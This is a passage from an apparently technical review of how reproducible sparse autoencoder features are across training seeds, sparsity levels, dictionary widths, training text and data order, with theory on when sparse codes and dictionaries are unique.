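Results also conflict on which designs agree best across seeds. In Song and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, the ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty had the lowest PW-MCC of seven designs, 0.47. Dead latents are a likely reason, because PW-MCC averages over the whole dictionary and the ReLU SAEs had many latents that rarely or never fired and matched poorly. Two such SAEs could agree closely on the latents they use and still get a low score. Computing PW-MCC on live latents alone would show how much of the conflict this explains. The ranking also changed between models. JumpReLU SAEs scored 0.49 on Pythia-160M and 0.74 on Gemma 2 2B, where they nearly tied for second place.

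### Ninety-six SAEs for one layer

The 75% in the table is an average over latents with very different probabilities of reappearing. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each on a billion tokens of web text. The reappearance probabilities had two peaks, a large one near 1 and a smaller one near 0. About 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable.

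If every latent had a 75% chance of reappearing in each other SAE, a typical one would turn up in about 71 of the 95, give or take four. Hardly any would reach the 91 required to count as stable, and none would fall to four or below. So chance variation around a common average can't explain the two peaks.

Thirty-eight percent of latents are neither stable nor unstable, although Gerasimov and colleagues describe the middle of the distribution as relatively empty. These latents must reappear a little over 60% of the time on average for the overall mean to be 0.75.

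The sizes of the groups vary with the layer. In GPT-2, 22% of latents were unstable and 34% were stable at layer 4, compared with 3% and 48% at layer 10. The same set of experiments gave 8% and 45% at layer 7, a few points away from the main result for that layer and width, so differences of a few points between layers or models don't mean much. Paulo and Belrose also saw lower overlap in early layers, but they saw it in the last layer too, with almost constant overlap in between.

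When comparing two models, how often each latent reappears across seeds matters more than the average rate. If a latent that reappears in 95% of reruns on the same model has no counterpart in an SAE for the updated model, the model has probably changed in some way. For a latent that reappears in only 5% of reruns, a missing counterpart is almost no evidence of a change.

### What unstable latents contribute

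Unstable latents could still be important to the reconstruction. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by masking latents, which means setting them to zero before the decoder runs. They masked either N random stable latents or 4N random unstable ones, then measured how much variance the reconstruction still explained. They repeated the draw ten times for each N.

The factor of four more than compensates for how rarely unstable latents fire. The average stable latent was active on 0.44% of tokens and the average unstable one on 0.18%, so four unstable latents together fire about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent. Masking the unstable latents still changed explained variance only slightly, while masking far fewer stable latents reduced it much more.

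At these frequencies, the roughly 1,600 unstable latents, which fire on 0.18% of tokens, account for only around three of the 64 latents active on a typical token. The stable group accounts for around 38, and the latents in between account for the rest.

To test whether the difference between stable and unstable latents matters for GPT-2's predictions, Gerasimov and colleagues replaced the model's layer-7 activations with the masked reconstructions and ran the remaining layers. Removing many unstable latents made next-token prediction only modestly worse, and removing far fewer stable ones did substantially more damage. They also ran both tests after rescaling each masked reconstruction to its original length, to check whether the damage came merely from shortening the vector.

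The masking tests match the two groups roughly for how often they fire, but not for how strongly. More of the stable latents fire strongly, so part of their larger effect may come from strength alone. The tests also average over ordinary text. A latent that fires on one token in 100,000 can hardly affect that average, even if it changes the model's output a lot when it fires. Someone monitoring a rare behaviour therefore shouldn't ignore a latent just because its average effect is small.

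### What unmatched latents respond to

Many latents without a counterpart have a clear description. Paulo and Belrose showed the language model Llama 3.1 70B Instruct 40 examples of text on which a latent fired and asked it for a short description. The model then used the description to judge which of 200 other passages would activate the latent. Half of the passages did activate it, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72, and a quarter of latents scored above 0.8.

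Latents found in more SAEs scored higher on average, but a significant fraction of those found in only one also scored well. One of these fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. The latent paired with it from the other seed had a cosine of only 0.10 with it and fired on characters inside longer words. Another unmatched latent, with a score of 0.91, fired on definite articles and other common words in legal and formal text. Paulo and Belrose chose these pairs because the latent from the first SAE scored high and the one from the second scored low, so the examples don't show how common such latents are. They do show that a single training run can miss features that a person would find meaningful.

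Matched latents with a low cosine usually have different descriptions. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 describe both latents in a matched pair and rate how similar the descriptions were from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below about 0.11 averaged 1.7. Each average is from only 20 sampled pairs, but the ratings rose steadily across all five ranges of cosine.

In the descriptions that Gerasimov and colleagues collected, many unstable latents respond to spelling, for example to words that start with "Tor", words that contain "br" followed by "on", or surnames that begin with "Hart". Stable latents more often respond to grammar or meaning, for example to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose, reflexive pronouns, or words about peace and calmness. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable latents and 11% of those of stable ones,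 while "phrase" appeared in 4% and 32%. These percentages exclude latents whose descriptions predicted their activity poorly.

The difference is regular enough to predict stability from the description alone. Gerasimov and colleagues showed GPT-5 100 descriptions with anonymous labels for the two groups, and it then labeled 88% of another 100 correctly. But they took these descriptions only from the two ends of the distribution, where the contrast is greatest. Latents that reappear in 5% to 10% of runs look much less like the unstable group, with "substring" and "phrase" each in about 21% of their descriptions. Some stable latents also respond to spelling, such as one for words that start with "L".

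### Frequent latents and rare ones

Part of the difference between stable and unstable latents may come from how often they fire, because an SAE has fewer examples of a rare pattern to learn from. Song and colleagues found that agreement rose steadily with firing frequency. Matched latents that fired at most 2.4 times per million tokens had a mean cosine of 0.51. The mean was 0.84 in the largest group, which fired between 54 and 1,200 times per million, and 0.96 for the 33 most frequent pairs.

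Paulo and Belrose found a less regular pattern. The latents that fired most often had counterparts in all eight other SAEs, and the ones that fired least often had none. Between these extremes, frequency fell over part of the range as agreement rose, and many latents without a match fired more often than latents that appeared in every SAE. In the blog post, EleutherAI suspected feature absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one in some of the cases the general one should cover. Different seeds could then divide the same cases differently. Paulo and Belrose later found no evidence of absorption in these SAEs, but the available test was designed mainly for the residual stream.

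The two studies also measure frequency differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. Paulo and Belrose use a latent's frequency in its own SAE, while Song and colleagues use the lower of the two frequencies in each matched pair. Suppose a latent that fires 5,000 times per million tokens has no real counterpart, and one-to-one matching pairs it with a leftover latent from the other SAE that fires 20 times per million. Song and colleagues would count this pair as rare, and its low cosine would fit the trend. Paulo and Belrose would count the first latent as frequent and unmatched. Their measure is better for deciding whether to trust a particular latent, since someone with a single SAE knows only that latent's own frequency, but a high frequency alone doesn't make the latent reproducible.

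### The same procedure on an untrained model

A clear description of a latent doesn't show that the model learned anything corresponding to it. When Gerasimov and colleagues used an untrained GPT-2 as a control, many descriptions scored highly even though few latents were stable. These descriptions must reflect patterns in the text or in how an untrained transformer processes it.

Heap et al. (2026), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, reached the same conclusion about description scores. They recommend routinely comparing results with a randomized model and measuring how abstract the features are.

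This weakens the case that Paulo and Belrose's unmatched latents correspond to separate concepts in Pythia-160M. The latent for Supreme Court citations has a high score and a plausible description, but these aren't enough to show that the model represents such citations as a separate concept. The latent's absence from the second SAE doesn't rule this out, because that SAE may cover the same citations with several other latents. Settling the question requires a test on the model itself, such as removing the latent's contribution from passages with citations and checking whether the predictions there change.

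## How sparsity, dictionary size and training data alter the result

Two groups that train SAEs on the same model usually differ in more than the seed. One may keep 32 latents active per token and the other 128, or one may train on web text and the other on chat logs. Each choice affects which features an SAE finds and how well two runs with identical settings agree.

### Sparsity and activation function

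Gerasimov and colleagues trained five SAE designs on the same layer of GPT-2, all with 16,384 latents:

| Design | Active latents per token | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
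| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

Raising k from 32 to 80 in a TopK SAE improves reconstruction but more than doubles the share of unstable latents. BatchTopK gives almost the same figures as TopK at k = 64, so applying the limit to a whole batch instead of each token seems to make no difference. HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary to work at several values of k, is more stable than either but reconstructs slightly less well.

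Designs are easier to compare at equal explained variance. TopK with 80 active latents and JumpReLU with 93 both reach 0.902, but 12% of the TopK latents are unstable, compared with 4% of the JumpReLU latents. JumpReLU's figures barely change between 29 and 93 active latents, so adding active latents doesn't reduce agreement equally in every design. The ReLU SAE with 91 active latents reconstructs about as well as the TopK SAE with 32, and 76% of its latents are stable, compared with 62% for TopK. However, it uses nearly three times as many active latents, which makes each activation harder to read.

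In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) tried much larger values of k. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 latents on Pythia-70M, using three seeds for each k, and called a latent stable if it had a match in both of the other runs. After a billion training tokens, 64% of latents were stable at k = 64, 56% at k = 128 and only 3% at k = 256.

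Dead latents explain part of the collapse at k = 256, where 69% of latents never fired, compared with 0.2% at k = 64 and 1.4% at k = 128. But only about 16% of the latents that did fire at k = 256 were stable. Lim and colleagues also fitted a separate similarity threshold to each k, and stability at k = 256 was still far lower than at the other values.

These checks show that dead latents don't simply dilute the average, but not that a healthy SAE with k = 256 would be as unstable. With 69% of latents dead, about 2,500 remain, and 256 of them fire on every token. The average surviving latent therefore fires on about one token in ten, compared with fewer than one in a hundred for the average latent at k = 64. The surviving latents at k = 256 are hardly sparse, so the fall from 64% to 56% is a better guide to the effect of k alone.

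Changing k also changes the features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, studied two embedding models, which represent a whole text as a single vector. On one of them, Google's gemini-embedding-2, they trained SAEs with 4,096 latents and k = 32. Changing the seed left 87% of latents with a match, while raising k to 128 left 72%. With 32,768 latents, the gap was smaller. A new seed left 54.5% matched, and raising k from 64 to 128 left 50.3%. Differences in seed could account for most of the loss after doubling k in the larger SAE, but only if the runs with different k also started from different weights. If they shared their starting weights, k has a larger effect than these figures suggest.

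### Feature splitting and absorption

A larger dictionary can represent more specific features. In Anthropic's SAEs for the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, a smaller dictionary had a broad latent for San Francisco, while a larger one had separate latents for places such as Alcatraz and the Presidio. Feature splitting is this replacement of one general latent with several narrower ones.

Absorption, in which a specific latent fires in place of a general one, can arise even when the SAE reconstructs perfectly. Suppose a model represents "starts with L" and "lion" along perpendicular unit vectors a and b. On the token "lion", both concepts are present at strength 1, so the activation is a + b. An SAE with one latent for each concept reconstructs it exactly, with two active latents whose strengths sum to 2. But if the "lion" latent has the decoder vector (a + b)/√2 instead of b, that latent can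 reconstruct the activation by itself, at a strength of √2, or about 1.41.

The second dictionary reconstructs just as well with fewer active latents and a lower L1 penalty, so training for sparsity favours it. In that dictionary, the "starts with L" latent fires on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion". Anyone relying on that latent would wrongly conclude that the model had missed the first letter of "lion".

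*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) derives both splitting and absorption from the training objective. The objective implies that no optimal latent fires only when a particular other latent is active. Separate latents for "lion" and "starts with L" would break this condition, since the word "lion" always starts with L. Absorption therefore doesn't indicate anything unusual in the model.

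The shortcut works perfectly only when the two concepts always occur in the same proportion. If "lion" varies in strength relative to "starts with L", no single direction fits every case, and separate latents reconstruct better. Training then favors keeping the latents separate if the sparsity constraint allows both to be active on the same token.

Peng and colleagues argue that splitting is often temporary. They imagine a model with concepts for pets, dogs and cats. If an SAE has only one latent for these concepts, it will fire on all pets. With two latents, the best arrangement is one for "pet and dog" and one for "pet and cat", so no latent fires on pets in general. With three, the SAE can represent all three concepts, provided that k is large enough for "pet" and "dog" to be active together.

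The SAEs for gemini-embedding-2 followed this pattern on words that begin with "a". At a width of 512, one latent activated on at least 88% of the words in each of four groups: words starting with "ab", "ah", "ap" and "as". At 2,048, the most general "a" latent still activated on every "ah" word, but on only 24% of the "ab" words, 34% of the "ap" words and 39% of the "as" words. Those three groups now had latents of their own. At 131,072, a general latent again activated on at least 93% of each group, alongside the more specific latents.

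The narrow dictionaries used k = 32 and the widest used k = 128. When Peng and colleagues raised k in the smaller dictionaries to match, the dip disappeared, which suggests that too small a k was the main cause. A researcher who used the 512-latent dictionary on one checkpoint and the 2,048-latent dictionary on the next would appear to see a general concept break up, even if the model had not changed.

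### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Feature splitting raises the question of whether a wider dictionary captures new information or only divides the same information more finely. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* introduced two techniques for answering it. One, SAE stitching, inserts latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent is "novel", meaning it supplies information the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the smaller SAE already covered that information and the latent has added it a second time. Such a latent can still replace its counterparts in the smaller SAE.

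The paper found latents of both kinds. The novel ones show that the smaller dictionary was incomplete, so a latent that appears only in the wider of two dictionaries may result from the extra width. This is a problem for comparisons like the one between Pythia-70M and Mamba-130M, whose dictionaries differed in width.

The second technique is the meta-SAE, an SAE trained on the decoder vectors of another SAE instead of on a model's activations. It rewrites each decoder vector as a sum of a few simpler directions. In one example, a latent for Einstein breaks down into directions for scientists, Germany and famous people. Many latents in large SAEs were combinations of this kind, often of latents from a smaller SAE. A wider dictionary therefore contains combinations as well as smaller parts, and the paper concludes that no width gives the one correct list of features.

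Peng and colleagues are more optimistic. They also find combinations, but mainly in dictionaries that are too narrow or have too small a k. For instance, one latent in their 4,096-wide dictionary fires on mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the 131,072-wide dictionary has separate latents for these. About 70% of the decoder directions at width 4,096 also had a match in each of five wider dictionaries, the widest of which had 32 times as many latents.

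At a width of 32,768, 48.5% of latents had a match in both larger dictionaries, not much below the 54.5% that had one in a rerun at the same width. Much of the apparent effect of width may therefore come from the seed. However, these results come from embedding models, and the researchers suggest testing residual streams next, since most SAE work takes place there.

### Width and agreement between seeds

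Very small dictionaries are highly repeatable. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an SAE with only 15 latents to sort the sentences in a model's written reasoning into types. When they retrained it with five seeds, an average of 14 of the 15 latents (93%) matched between runs.

For gemini-embedding-2, Peng and colleagues report that two runs with different seeds shared 91.8% of their latents at width 512, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. Between the last two widths, k also doubled from 32 to 64, and a larger k lowers agreement. In the GPT-2 experiments, the same doubling in TopK SAEs reduced the stable share by about ten percentage points. The comparison is rough because the models and measures differ, but k alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 30 points.

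Training length may explain some of the rest. All three sizes were trained on about two billion embeddings, so the average latent fired about 16 million times at width 4,096 but only 4 million times at width 32,768. Training the wider dictionary for longer would show how much of the drop comes from undertraining.

Paulo and Belrose likewise found that overlap falls as width increases when k and the number of training tokens are held fixed. But Gerasimov and colleagues found no consistent trend across TopK SAEs with 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 latents. As width increased, the share of unstable latents fell from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2, but rose from 6% to 10% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the share of stable latents fell from 68% to 51%.

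A jump this large after one doubling suggests that something went wrong in training. Many latents may have died, as they did at k = 256 in Pythia-70M. The GPT-2 result is harder to dismiss. It shows that agreement doesn't always fall as width increases, so anyone who needs the rerun rate for a particular layer and width has to measure it there.

High agreement at small widths doesn't make small dictionaries better for tracking concepts. The latent that mixes electrical transformers with the Transformers films comes from a width at which 87% of latents match across seeds. Such a latent could reappear in every run and still be useless for detecting whether a model's concept of electrical transformers has changed.

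### Training length

Longer training improves agreement between runs, but with diminishing returns. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs with k = 64 on GPT-2, using 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell quickly at first, then levelled off near 8%. It was already about 10% at a billion tokens, so the last tenfold increase in data lowered it by only about two percentage points. The stable share was still rising slowly at the end, so most of the late improvement must have come from latents that already reappeared in some runs and now reappeared in nearly all.

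The early gains are much larger. Lim and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M with k = 64. Among the latents that had a match in both other runs or in neither, the share with a match in both rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion. But at k = 256, almost no latents were stable at any point in training.

The latents that are stable early in training also differ from those that are stable later. Lim and colleagues trained a classifier to predict stability from six statistics of a single run, such as how often and how strongly a latent fires. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.94 on SAEs trained for 50 million tokens. The same classifier scored only 0.70 on SAEs trained for a billion tokens.

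Paulo and Belrose conclude that absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. They point out that absorption is more common when k is small and when training is long, yet both conditions raise overlap. Only the trend with width is consistent with absorption causing the disagreement, since wider SAEs absorb more and, in their experiments, overlap less.

### Training text

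An SAE learns features of a model's activations on particular texts, so it can miss a concept that those texts seldom involve. The research note *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* shows this with refusal, a chat model's habit of declining harmful requests. The researchers trained two SAEs on activations from Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, one using the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and the other using LmSys-Chat-1M, a set of conversations with chatbots. Both were ReLU SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings.

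The test measured how many latents each SAE needed to reconstruct the model's "refusal direction", which is the average activation on harmful instructions minus the average on harmless ones. Earlier work had found that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. A single latent from the chat-trained SAE reconstructed it better than 32 latents from the Pile-trained SAE. The chat-trained SAE's three most relevant latents fired at the end of harmful or harmless requests, while two of the Pile-trained SAE's top three fired at the end of the assistant's replies and on line breaks, often in text about chemistry.

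The Pile-trained SAE did have a latent related to harm, but it fired on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists" rather than on harmful requests. The researchers suggest that harmful text is common enough in the Pile for the SAE to learn a latent for it, while harmful instructions are too rare. Standard quality measures gave little indication of such a large gap. On chat data, the chat-trained SAE explained 81% of the variance and the Pile-trained SAE explained 75%.

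The researchers also trained two SAEs on the base model, Qwen before chat training, again one on each text collection. The SAE trained on the base model with chat data reconstructed the chat model's refusal direction better than the SAE trained on the chat model with the Pile, so the choice of text mattered more than the model. If someone had compared only these two SAEs, refusal would have seemed to fade during chat training.

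Only one SAE was trained for each combination of model and text, so the experiment does not directly control for the seed. Seed differences are unlikely to explain the result, however, because SAEs trained on chat data did better on both the base model and the chat model, and ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are the design that varies least between seeds.

Peng and colleagues measured how training text affects a whole dictionary. They split twelve datasets into Wikipedia and non-Wikipedia groups, split them again into two random groups, and trained a dictionary of 16,384 latents on each group and on the full collection. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across pairs of these dictionaries. Latents that fired often on the training data of both dictionaries were much more likely to match, as we would expect if an SAE uses its limited latents for the most common patterns.

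The seed-only comparisons did not include a width of 16,384. The match rates at the neighbouring widths tested were 87.0% and 54.5%, so the rate at 16,384 is probably between them. If so, differences in seed might explain most of the mismatch when the match rate across two text collections is 59%, but a rate of 26% is low enough to imply that the text also has a real effect.

Text that is unfamiliar to the model may also reduce agreement between seeds. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *FaithfulSAE* by training autoencoders on text the model had generated from only a start-of-document marker. They compared this with training on three sets of instructions and answers, a kind of text that the Pythia models weren't trained to produce. For Pythia 2.8B, autoencoders with different seeds shared 29% of their latents when trained on the model's own text, 22% on each of two instruction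 sets and 13% on the third. For Pythia 1.4B, they shared about 71% on the model's own text and on two of the instruction sets, and 61% on the third.

Training on text generated by the model itself gave lower agreement between seeds than training on the Pile in all five models tested, and lower agreement than training on FineWeb, another web collection, in four of them. The differences were at most about four percentage points, and each figure comes from a single pair of seeds. Cho and colleagues think web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned.

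Most of these SAEs were trained on only 100 million tokens, and agreement was still rising steeply at that point in the Pythia-70M experiments. SAEs trained on some datasets may just be reaching the same level of agreement sooner, and longer runs would show whether the differences last.

A dictionary can also fit poorly on new text. Dorrell found that real SAEs satisfy the conditions for an optimal dictionary on their own training data, but increasingly break them as the test data become less similar to the training data. If researchers compare two checkpoints on text unlike the SAE's training text, odd firing patterns may come from this mismatch.

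### Data order

Researchers have hardly studied the effect of data order by itself. Lim and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose, and Gerasimov and colleagues all kept the order fixed across runs, which probably makes the runs more alike. Both SAEs adjust to the same examples at each step, so an unusual batch moves them in similar ways. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this likely made their seeds easier to match, and that they don't know whether the features would remain stable if the data were reordered.

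Braun and colleagues used a seed that set both the starting weights and the text samples for training and evaluation. Their standard SAEs still learned similar features when the seed changed, which suggests that neither the starting weights nor the choice of samples matters much for ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty. But they didn't vary the two separately or test TopK SAEs, and they used only two seeds.

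Training several SAEs from identical initial weights, with the data shuffled differently for each, would isolate the effect of data order. Adding a second group with different initial weights and the same data order, and a third group that varies both, would show how the two effects combine. None of these studies included the first group.

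## Why training does not settle on one dictionary

Training runs with the same data, data order and settings still produce different dictionaries. Either several dictionaries are about equally good, or one is best and training often fails to find it. Dictionary learning, a field of signal processing older than SAEs, has theorems about when only one dictionary fits the data. SAEs for language models violate most of the theorems' assumptions, and those violations suggest why the dictionaries might differ.

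### When a sparse code is unique

Suppose that we already have the dictionary D and that x is an exact sum of at most k of its vectors. The code z is unique if D meets the spark condition, which Song and colleagues define as

Dz = Dz′ only if z = z′,

for all codes z and z′ with at most k nonzero entries. This is equivalent to requiring every set of 2k decoder vectors to be linearly independent, so that none of them is a weighted sum of the others.

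The three directions in the plane meet this condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2, because they sum to zero. For example, the activation 2d₁ + d₂ equals d₁ − d₃, so two different codes with two nonzero entries produce the same vector. An SAE whose latents can't be negative can use only the first code. Banning negative values can therefore make a code unique even when the spark condition fails.

Nobody can check every set of 2k vectors in a large dictionary. Donoho and Elad (2003) proved a simpler test, which uses the coherence μ, the largest absolute cosine between any two decoder vectors. The code is unique if

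μ < 1/(2k − 1).

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, rely on the same bound in a theorem about SAEs, but real SAEs are far from meeting it. For k = 64, the coherence would have to be below 0.008, but 16,384 vectors in GPT-2's 768 dimensions can't have a coherence below about 0.035. At that minimum, the test could guarantee uniqueness for at most 14 active latents. Trained dictionaries have much higher coherence. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* points out that they often contain pairs of vectors in nearly opposite directions, which have an absolute cosine close to 1.

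Codes may still be unique when a dictionary fails the coherence test. The spark condition is much weaker, and randomly chosen vectors in 768 dimensions almost always satisfy it for k up to 384. But it applies only when the sum equals the activation exactly. If the SAE leaves some error, two very different codes may fit the activation equally well.

An SAE also has to learn D, which requires a stronger theorem. Song and colleagues adapt one from Hillar and Sommer (2015). For a dictionary of width n, there is a set of

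k × (n choose k)²

sparse codes that settles the matter. Any two dictionaries that satisfy the spark condition and exactly reproduce the data from those codes, using k active latents or fewer, must be the same apart from order and scale.

The formula gives 940,800 examples for Song and colleagues' small synthetic problem, which has 16 directions with three active at a time, and more than 10³⁶² for 16,384 latents and k = 64. These numbers are sufficient but not necessary. TopK SAEs trained on only 50,000 examples of the small problem recovered the true directions with a mean cosine of 0.97. ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reached 0.63, although they are the more repeatable design on GPT-2.

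Peng and colleagues prove a theorem that also covers dictionaries of other sizes. They assume that a true dictionary describes every activation exactly with at most K concepts, and that the data include every combination of K concepts. Under these assumptions, any smaller dictionary that is also exact must use at least 2K latents on some inputs. In their example, someone merges "tree" and "sidewalk" into one word to save space, and then needs a second word meaning "no sidewalk" to describe a tree alone.

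Language-model activations violate these assumptions. The GPT-2 SAEs with k = 64 leave 11% of the variance unexplained, so their reconstruction is not exact. Real text also doesn't contain every combination of concepts. For example, "lion" never occurs without an initial L. Song and colleagues note that researchers can measure reconstruction error but can't verify that the data include the codes the theorem requires. They therefore treat high agreement between real SAEs as evidence of consistency, not as a consequence of the theorem.

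### Identifiability

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* states its definition of identifiability with two tolerances, one for codes and one for dictionaries. Take two SAEs of the same design, with encoders f and f′ and decoders D and D′, trained independently on unlimited data. The design is nearly identifiable if some reordering of the latents, with sign flips allowed, gives

‖f(x) − Πf′(x)‖ ≤ ε_z for almost every x, and

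‖D − D′Πᵀ‖ ≤ ε_D,

where the matrix Π does the reordering. Large enough tolerances would let almost any pair of SAEs pass, so the definition is useful only when ε_z and ε_D are small.

The definition covers codes as well as dictionaries because two SAEs can share a dictionary and still encode the same activation differently. The paper proves this with a dictionary containing two perpendicular vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two more in the same plane, such as (0.89, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.89). The activation (1, 1) is the sum of the first pair and also 0.75 times the sum of the second pair. Both codes use two latents and reconstruct the activation equally well.

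This theorem proves that one specially built dictionary has ambiguous codes, but not that training is likely to find such a dictionary. That result is much weaker than the paper's interpretation, which is that SAEs are highly unstable. All the vectors in the construction lie in a k-dimensional space, so with k = 64 such a dictionary could not represent most of a 768-dimensional activation.

The experiments are better evidence of instability. For TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M with 4,096 latents and k = 40, the mean decoder cosine between seeds was 0.81. After matching, the latents active on a token had an intersection-over-union of 0.40, so two SAEs typically shared about 23 of their 40 active latents. Although their dictionaries were similar, the SAEs represented the same token with quite different sets of latents.

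A second theorem in the paper gives conditions under which both the dictionary and the codes nearly agree. Reconstruction error must be low on almost every input, concepts must occur in varied combinations, and the combined set of decoder vectors active on any two inputs must be close to perpendicular. The remaining disagreement shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does. The requirement on decoder vectors is looser than the classical one because it covers only the combinations of latents that occur, rather than every possible combination. However, the guarantee is weak at the error levels of current SAEs.

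### Many local optima

Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the loss function's many local optima, which are solutions that no small adjustment improves. The starting weights determine which one a run reaches. They say they would have expected these optima to share more features.

To explain why the features differ, we need a reason for the optima to contain different latents. Having many optima isn't enough, because reordering the latents in any solution gives a huge number of other solutions with the same latents.

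Dead latents could be one reason that different seeds give different dictionaries. A ReLU has zero slope for negative inputs, so a latent whose input stays negative gets no training signal. The starting weights affect which latents die this way. In *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) tested an extreme case using synthetic data whose directions shared a strong common component. More than 95% of the latents in TopK SAEs died at typical sparsity levels. However, Chaudhry and colleagues did not use the extra loss that revives dead latents, while the studies of reappearance in GPT-2 and Pythia-70M did. Deaths on this scale are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement in those studies, except perhaps at k = 256.

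Gerasimov and colleagues roughly tested whether training simply gets trapped in poor solutions, in which case a run that starts from a better one should stay there. They collected latents that reappeared often across several runs, built a new SAE from them and trained it briefly. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE, so a dictionary made largely of repeatable latents is about as good as those training normally finds. But during the brief training, some latents moved toward directions that rarely reappear.

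This suggests that minimizing the loss itself pushes some latents toward directions that don't recur across seeds. It also suggests that many dictionaries have nearly the same loss, so small differences in the starting weights can determine which one training reaches. Local optima partly explain how seeds lead to different dictionaries, but something else must explain why the losses are so close.

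### An encoder that is too simple

Finding the best sparse code for an activation requires a search, because how much each latent should contribute depends on which others are active. An SAE's encoder instead computes each latent's value once, then applies a threshold or keeps the largest values. In the plane example, the encoder therefore missed the second concept, even though the dictionary contained the right direction.

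The best code can also be hard to predict because small changes in x can change it a lot. If two active decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.9, a small change in x along the difference between them changes the code by about three times as much. If the vectors were perpendicular, the code would change by the same amount as x. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that this sensitivity makes the best code under an L1 penalty too unstable for a simple encoder to learn. They propose this as a cause of dead latents and did not compare seeds, but the encoder's errors could also lead two runs to different dictionaries.

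*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* tests the encoder more directly by replacing the usual single step with five, each correcting the code from the step before. Both the one-step and five-step SAEs allow negative latents and include a penalty that keeps active decoder vectors close to perpendicular.

| Activations | Encoder steps | Reconstruction error | Mean decoder cosine | Overlap of active latents |
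|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1 | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | 5 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |
| DINOv2 | 1 | 0.237 | 0.846 | 0.585 |
| DINOv2 | 5 | 0.191 | 0.807 | 0.356 |

The better encoder removed nearly all disagreement between seeds on synthetic data built from 4,096 independent random directions. On real activations, it improved the reconstruction but increased the disagreement.

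A separate check supports the same conclusion. The researchers kept the trained dictionaries but replaced the encoder with orthogonal matching pursuit, a search that adds one latent at a time and refits the whole code after each addition. On the synthetic data, this raised the overlap for the one-step SAEs from 0.49 to 0.91, so the dictionaries supported consistent codes that the encoder had failed to find. But on Pythia-160M, it lowered the overlap from 0.53 to 0.47. A simple encoder may make these SAEs somewhat less accurate, but it doesn't appear to be why they differ across seeds.

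The paper concludes that the main remaining obstacle is probably optimization. That is possible, but the results could have another explanation. A more flexible encoder might make more dictionaries workable, so different runs could still learn different dictionaries even with perfect optimization. The researchers also mention that their SAEs may be too small to represent the activations properly.

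### Concepts inside other concepts

Paulo and Belrose suggest thinking of features as categories that can be divided into subcategories. If a dictionary is too small to give each category its own latent, there may be several equally good ways to combine the categories.

Suppose dogs, cats and horses are equally common, and a model represents each as the sum of a shared "animal" direction and a direction of its own. All four directions are perpendicular and have length one. An SAE has two latents for these animals and may use only one at a time. Its best option is to give one animal its own latent and let the other two share. This captures five sixths of the total squared length, whichever animal gets its own latent. An SAE trained with one seed may therefore learn "dog" and "cat or horse", while an SAE trained with another learns "cat" and "dog or horse".

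But these differences would be hard to see in a comparison of decoder vectors. The "dog" latent has a cosine of 0.87 with "dog or horse", as does "cat" with "cat or horse". All the latents would pass a 0.7 threshold even though none has a true counterpart in the other dictionary. Different groupings of this kind may therefore explain some of the near misses between seeds, but they can't readily explain pairs with cosines of 0.1 or 0.3.

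The tie also depends on the animals being equally common. If horses are rarer, the SAE does best when the shared latent fits the more common animal more closely. Peng and colleagues prove a more general result, which they call the recovery principle. A larger dictionary recovers more of the true concepts, starting with the most frequent, if its sparsity is suitable and its loss is within a constant factor of the best possible. They extend this to hierarchies, where a large enough dictionary should recover general and specific concepts together.

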